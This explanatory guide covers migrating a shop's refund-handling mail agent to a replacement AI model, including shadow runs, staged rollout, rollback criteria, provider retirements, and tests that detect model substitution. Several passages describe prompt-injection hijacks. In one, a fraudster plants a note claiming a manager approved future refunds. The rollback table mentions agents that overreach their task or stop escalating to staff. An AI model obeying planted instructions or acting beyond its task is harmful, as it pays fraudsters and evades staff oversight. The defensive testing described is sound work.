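The change can start with a shadow run, in which the replacement receives a copy of each live message and drafts a reply, but only the frontier model's replies and refunds take effect. OpenAI similarly advises developers, alongside its list of retiring models, to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, delay and cost before moving live traffic. The shop has already replayed old mail, but old mail doesn't cover this week's new products or any tricks fraudsters have started using since. At 100,000 messages a month, a week of shadowing costs about $1,850 in model fees.

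The shadow model needs a stand-in for the payment tool, as in the replay. It could also leak data by opening a web address that contains a customer's details, so the engineer should block its outgoing connections. If the replacement comes from a new provider, that provider receives customers' letters from the first day, so the shop has to agree on data terms with it before the run starts.

A shadow run is also the fastest way to check for rare mistakes. The shop gets about 5,000 refund requests a month, so a replacement that shadows all of them handles 3,000 in about 18 days. If it makes no wrongful payment in that time, the rule of three puts the rate below one in a thousand. If the replacement handled one refund request in ten live, collecting the same evidence would take about six months.

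The replacement can then start answering customers, perhaps handling 5% of parcel enquiries without access to the payment tool. The program should assign each customer to one model, so that nobody changes model mid-conversation. Such a small share protects ordinary customers but does less to keep out a fraudster, who has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of reaching the replacement at least once by writing from 12 addresses.

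As with the margin, the engineer should write down in advance what the replacement must achieve before it takes on more work. The shop might give it 5% of parcel enquiries, then 25%, then all of them, then refunds under $20, and finally the rest. Each step should last at least a full week, since weekend mail may differ from weekday mail. The replacement moves to the next step only if the share of its replies that staff corrected was at most 3 percentage points higher than the frontier model's share in the same week.

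### When to go back

The shop also needs to decide in advance what would make it return to the old model.

| Signal | What it may mean | When to go back |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software or sandbox blocks a tool call | The model misread a rule or followed a planted instruction | At the first call that would have harmed a customer, or when the rate passes a set limit |
| The agent reads or changes something outside its task | Overreach or a hijack | At the first confirmed case |
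| The agent passes more or fewer cases to staff | More: it can't do the work. Fewer: it may have stopped asking | When the rate moves past a set limit in either direction |
| Staff or customers correct more of its work | Lower quality | When the weekly rate passes a set limit |

Ordinary mistakes vary too much from day to day for a daily count to be reliable. Suppose the replacement answers 5% of the mail, or 167 messages a day, and staff normally correct 8% of its replies. They would correct about 13 a day, and anything from 6 to 20 would be unremarkable. If the shop switches back to the old model when the count is three standard deviations above normal, and the true rate rises to 12%, a daily count would trigger the switch only about one day in seven, while a weekly count would trigger it about 95% of the time.

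A successful attack may trigger none of these signals. In the earlier example, with 20 hostile messages a month and a 3% hijack rate, a replacement that answers 5% of the mail receives about one hostile message a month and is hijacked about once in three years. The shop would see no hijack in 97% of months, even though this model is 15 times as easy to hijack as the frontier model. A hijack may also look like an ordinary refund, with no blocked call and no complaint.

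The engineer can get better evidence by using test accounts to send the live agent attack letters about orders marked as fake in the payment software. Fifty letters a week, with new wording each time, would show far more about how well the agent resists attacks than months without an incident. They would also show whether the alarms work.

Rolling back should take minutes, and the engineer should practise it before an emergency. The engineer must restore the old model's name and everything else changed for the replacement, including the prompt, reasoning setting, filter thresholds and confirmation policy. The shop must also keep its account with the old provider open, with usage limits high enough for a full day's mail.

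Switching back to the frontier model doesn't undo what the replacement did. Staff need a list of every refund it paid and every record it changed, including any notes it added, which are easy to overlook. If a fraudster got the replacement to note in an order record that a manager had approved future refunds, the frontier model will read that note once it is back in use and may treat it as genuine.

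### Replacements the company did not choose

Sometimes the provider changes the model. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with a new default model for Free and Go users and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users. Codex still ran the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so an engineer who tested a prompt on "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT and then used it in Codex had tested it on a different model from the one Codex ran.

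A model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. OpenAI compared three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on deliberately difficult prompts. The share of acceptable replies to prompts about gore rose from 60.4% at launch to 82.7% after the June update. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, it rose from 83.9% to 96.7%, then fell to 90.1% with the August Sol version. OpenAI calls that fall statistically significant but did not see more bad replies in its trials with real users. It is still investigating the difference. These scores measure harmful content, so they don't show whether resistance to prompt injection also changed.

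OpenAI also removes models from its products. According to *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site 财经网, OpenAI announced in September that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October, on every subscription plan. It told Codex users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's workplace test, Sol caused unwanted outcomes more than twice as often as Astra, which cost twice as much per input token as Sol did at launch.

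TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol will leave all three products on 23 December, ten weeks after GPT-5.5. Anyone who chose Sol will have to switch again. OpenAI says it will generally retire models that are two generations old, to free computing capacity for newer ones. One user complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research. If others have the same problem, some security work may stop or move to a model nobody has tested for it.

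A forced change can also move a company to a lower price tier. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4, a former flagship, would leave Codex on 31 August for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, and recommended the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra instead. Terra had done much better than GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's test of known injections, so the switch probably improved resistance to familiar attacks. OpenAI told customers to update workspace defaults, saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before the cut-off. Scheduled tasks are easy to forget because they often run unattended.

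A change to a default setting can move users to a different model tier. From 26 October, some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work might find GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in a preset that had used GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort, according to OpenAI's release notes (*ملاحظات الإصدار*). The new model is in a lower price tier but runs at higher effort, so earlier tests of the preset are a poor guide to how it behaves now. A company can avoid this by telling staff which model to select for sensitive work instead of relying on the preset.

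### Retirements and pinned versions

Companies that reach a model through the API, the programming interface that the shop's agent uses, have more control because they can pin a version by naming a dated release, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. If they use a general name such as gpt-5, the model may switch to a newer release even though their code hasn't changed.

A pin lasts only until the provider retires the version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's list of models has a field for the shutdown date, so software can check it automatically. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether switching from the dated name for GPT-5 mini to the general one would count as a migration.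 Switching wouldn't help, because OpenAI's list gives both names the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026.

The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. The forum thread lists GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but OpenAI later listed GPT-6.1 Sol, and by December TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Sol. A company that waited for the final recommendation would have had little time to test it, while one that tested GPT-5.5 early could still use that model, since TecAdmin found no API shutdown date for it.

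When a provider retires a model, the recommended replacement can cost more, which may push a company towards a cheaper tier. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens, and its recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1.00. TecAdmin suggests that high-volume users try GPT-6 Luna first, at $0.10, and OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Switching to Luna may be sensible for sorting mail, but an agent that reads messages from strangers needs to go through the attack tests again.

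The settings may not carry over either. GPT-5 accepted a reasoning setting called "minimal", which the three recommended replacements lack. GPT-6.2 Sol also rejects "none", so its lowest setting is "low". A company that ran GPT-5 on "minimal" must change both the model and the reasoning effort, and should test the new combination. Fine-tuned versions, which a company has trained further on its own examples, stop working on the same day as the model they came from. OpenAI will stop letting even existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, so a company that had trained its model to ignore planted instructions may not be able to repeat that training there.

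Providers also differ in how they handle requests for retired models. OpenAI returns an error, and Google Cloud's *model versions* describes the same result on its platform. But TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google's separate Gemini API would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both replacements are from a newer generation but a lower tier.

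Rerouting is convenient for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. For an agent that pays refunds, an error is usually safer, because the mail waits until someone has tested the new model. The engineer can get the same protection under rerouting if the provider returns the name of the model that answered. The shop's program can then check the name against an approved list and stop if it isn't there.

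Pinning keeps the model the same, but the provider can still change its classifiers, abuse monitoring or hardware. A pinned model also keeps its old weaknesses, while newer models may resist attacks better. The shop should therefore repeat its attack tests on a schedule, even if the model's name hasn't changed, and test newer models too.

### Checking which model a provider serves

A pin also relies on the provider's honesty. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a hosting company could advertise the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B but run the 70B version or a quantized copy to cut its costs. The customer would then be using a cheaper model without knowing it, which would raise the same security questions as a planned switch.

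Asking the model what it is doesn't reliably identify it, because its answer depends on its training and instructions, and a provider can write any name in the response. Fingerprinting tools, which identify a model from patterns in its writing, can help distinguish different models. But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research showing that they fail to detect quantized copies, whose writing is very similar to the original's.

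The rank-based test needs a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester might collect 99 answers from the trusted copy and one from the provider's service. The tester scores all 100, for example by how likely the trusted copy was to write each, and notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so its ranks over many prompts should be evenly spread. If they bunch together, the service is running something else. The researchers tried the test on quantized, fine-tuned and completely replaced models, and compared it with two older tests on three public services.

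Such tests can raise a false alarm or miss a real substitution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, report that their test had a median detection rate of about 77% for altered models, using around ten answers per prompt. Of the 31 commercial Llama services they tested, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original parameters. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since compression the host disclosed or a fault in its software can also cause one.

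A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by substituting the model for only some requests. Suppose the genuine model gives a certain answer to a set of test questions 70% of the time, and the substitute gives it 60% of the time. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 136 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a full substitution. If the provider sends only one request in five to the substitute, the overall rate of that answer falls only to 68%, and the shop needs about 3,300 questions. Cutting the share of substituted requests to a fifth requires about 25 times as many questions because the number needed grows roughly with the square of the reduction.

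A 5% false-alarm rate would also be too high for a nightly test, because the shop would get about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter cut-off reduces these, but the test then misses more substitutions unless the shop asks more questions.

The provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The shop's test questions should therefore look like its ordinary mail and be mixed in with it. Some should be attack letters that the genuine model usually but not always resists, since compression is most likely to change close decisions.

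With a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol, the shop has no trusted copy of the model to test against. It can run the test set when it approves the model, save the answers and compare them with later answers to the same tests. This can detect a change, but it can't show whether the provider was serving the model it named on the first day.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses a stronger remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer's hardware that can produce a signed statement of which software it is running. A customer could check the signature instead of guessing from the answers, but only if the provider installs and offers the system.

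### Records and legal duties

To investigate any of these changes, the shop has to know which model took each action. For each action, it should record the time, the host, the model name the service returned, the reasoning setting, the versions of the prompt and filters, and the tools the agent could use. For each change of model, it should keep the margin, the test results, the criteria for widening the new model's use and for rolling back, and the name of the person who approved the change. It should store these records itself, because a provider may close the service that holds them. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluations dashboard and its store of reusable prompts.

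Changing the model also has legal consequences for some systems. The strictest rules in the European Union's AI Act (2024) cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The shop's mail agent is probably not one of them.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It doesn't list model swaps, but an unplanned one may well count. Moving a recruitment tool to a cheaper model, for example, doesn't change its purpose but could easily affect compliance, because the requirements include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker can reduce the risk of needing a new assessment by describing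 future model changes, and the tests they must pass, in the original one.

Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system bought from someone else takes on the provider's legal duties for it. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and both providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a later model swap could end its exemption.

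In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to validate models again after material changes and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. Such guidance is not law, but examiners refer to it when they inspect a bank. The regulators wrote SR 11-7 for the statistical models of the time, so a bank should ask its supervisor which guidance is now in force and whether it covers generative AI.

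NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations monitor the pre-trained models they build on, plan for changes and recovery after release, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't behave as intended.
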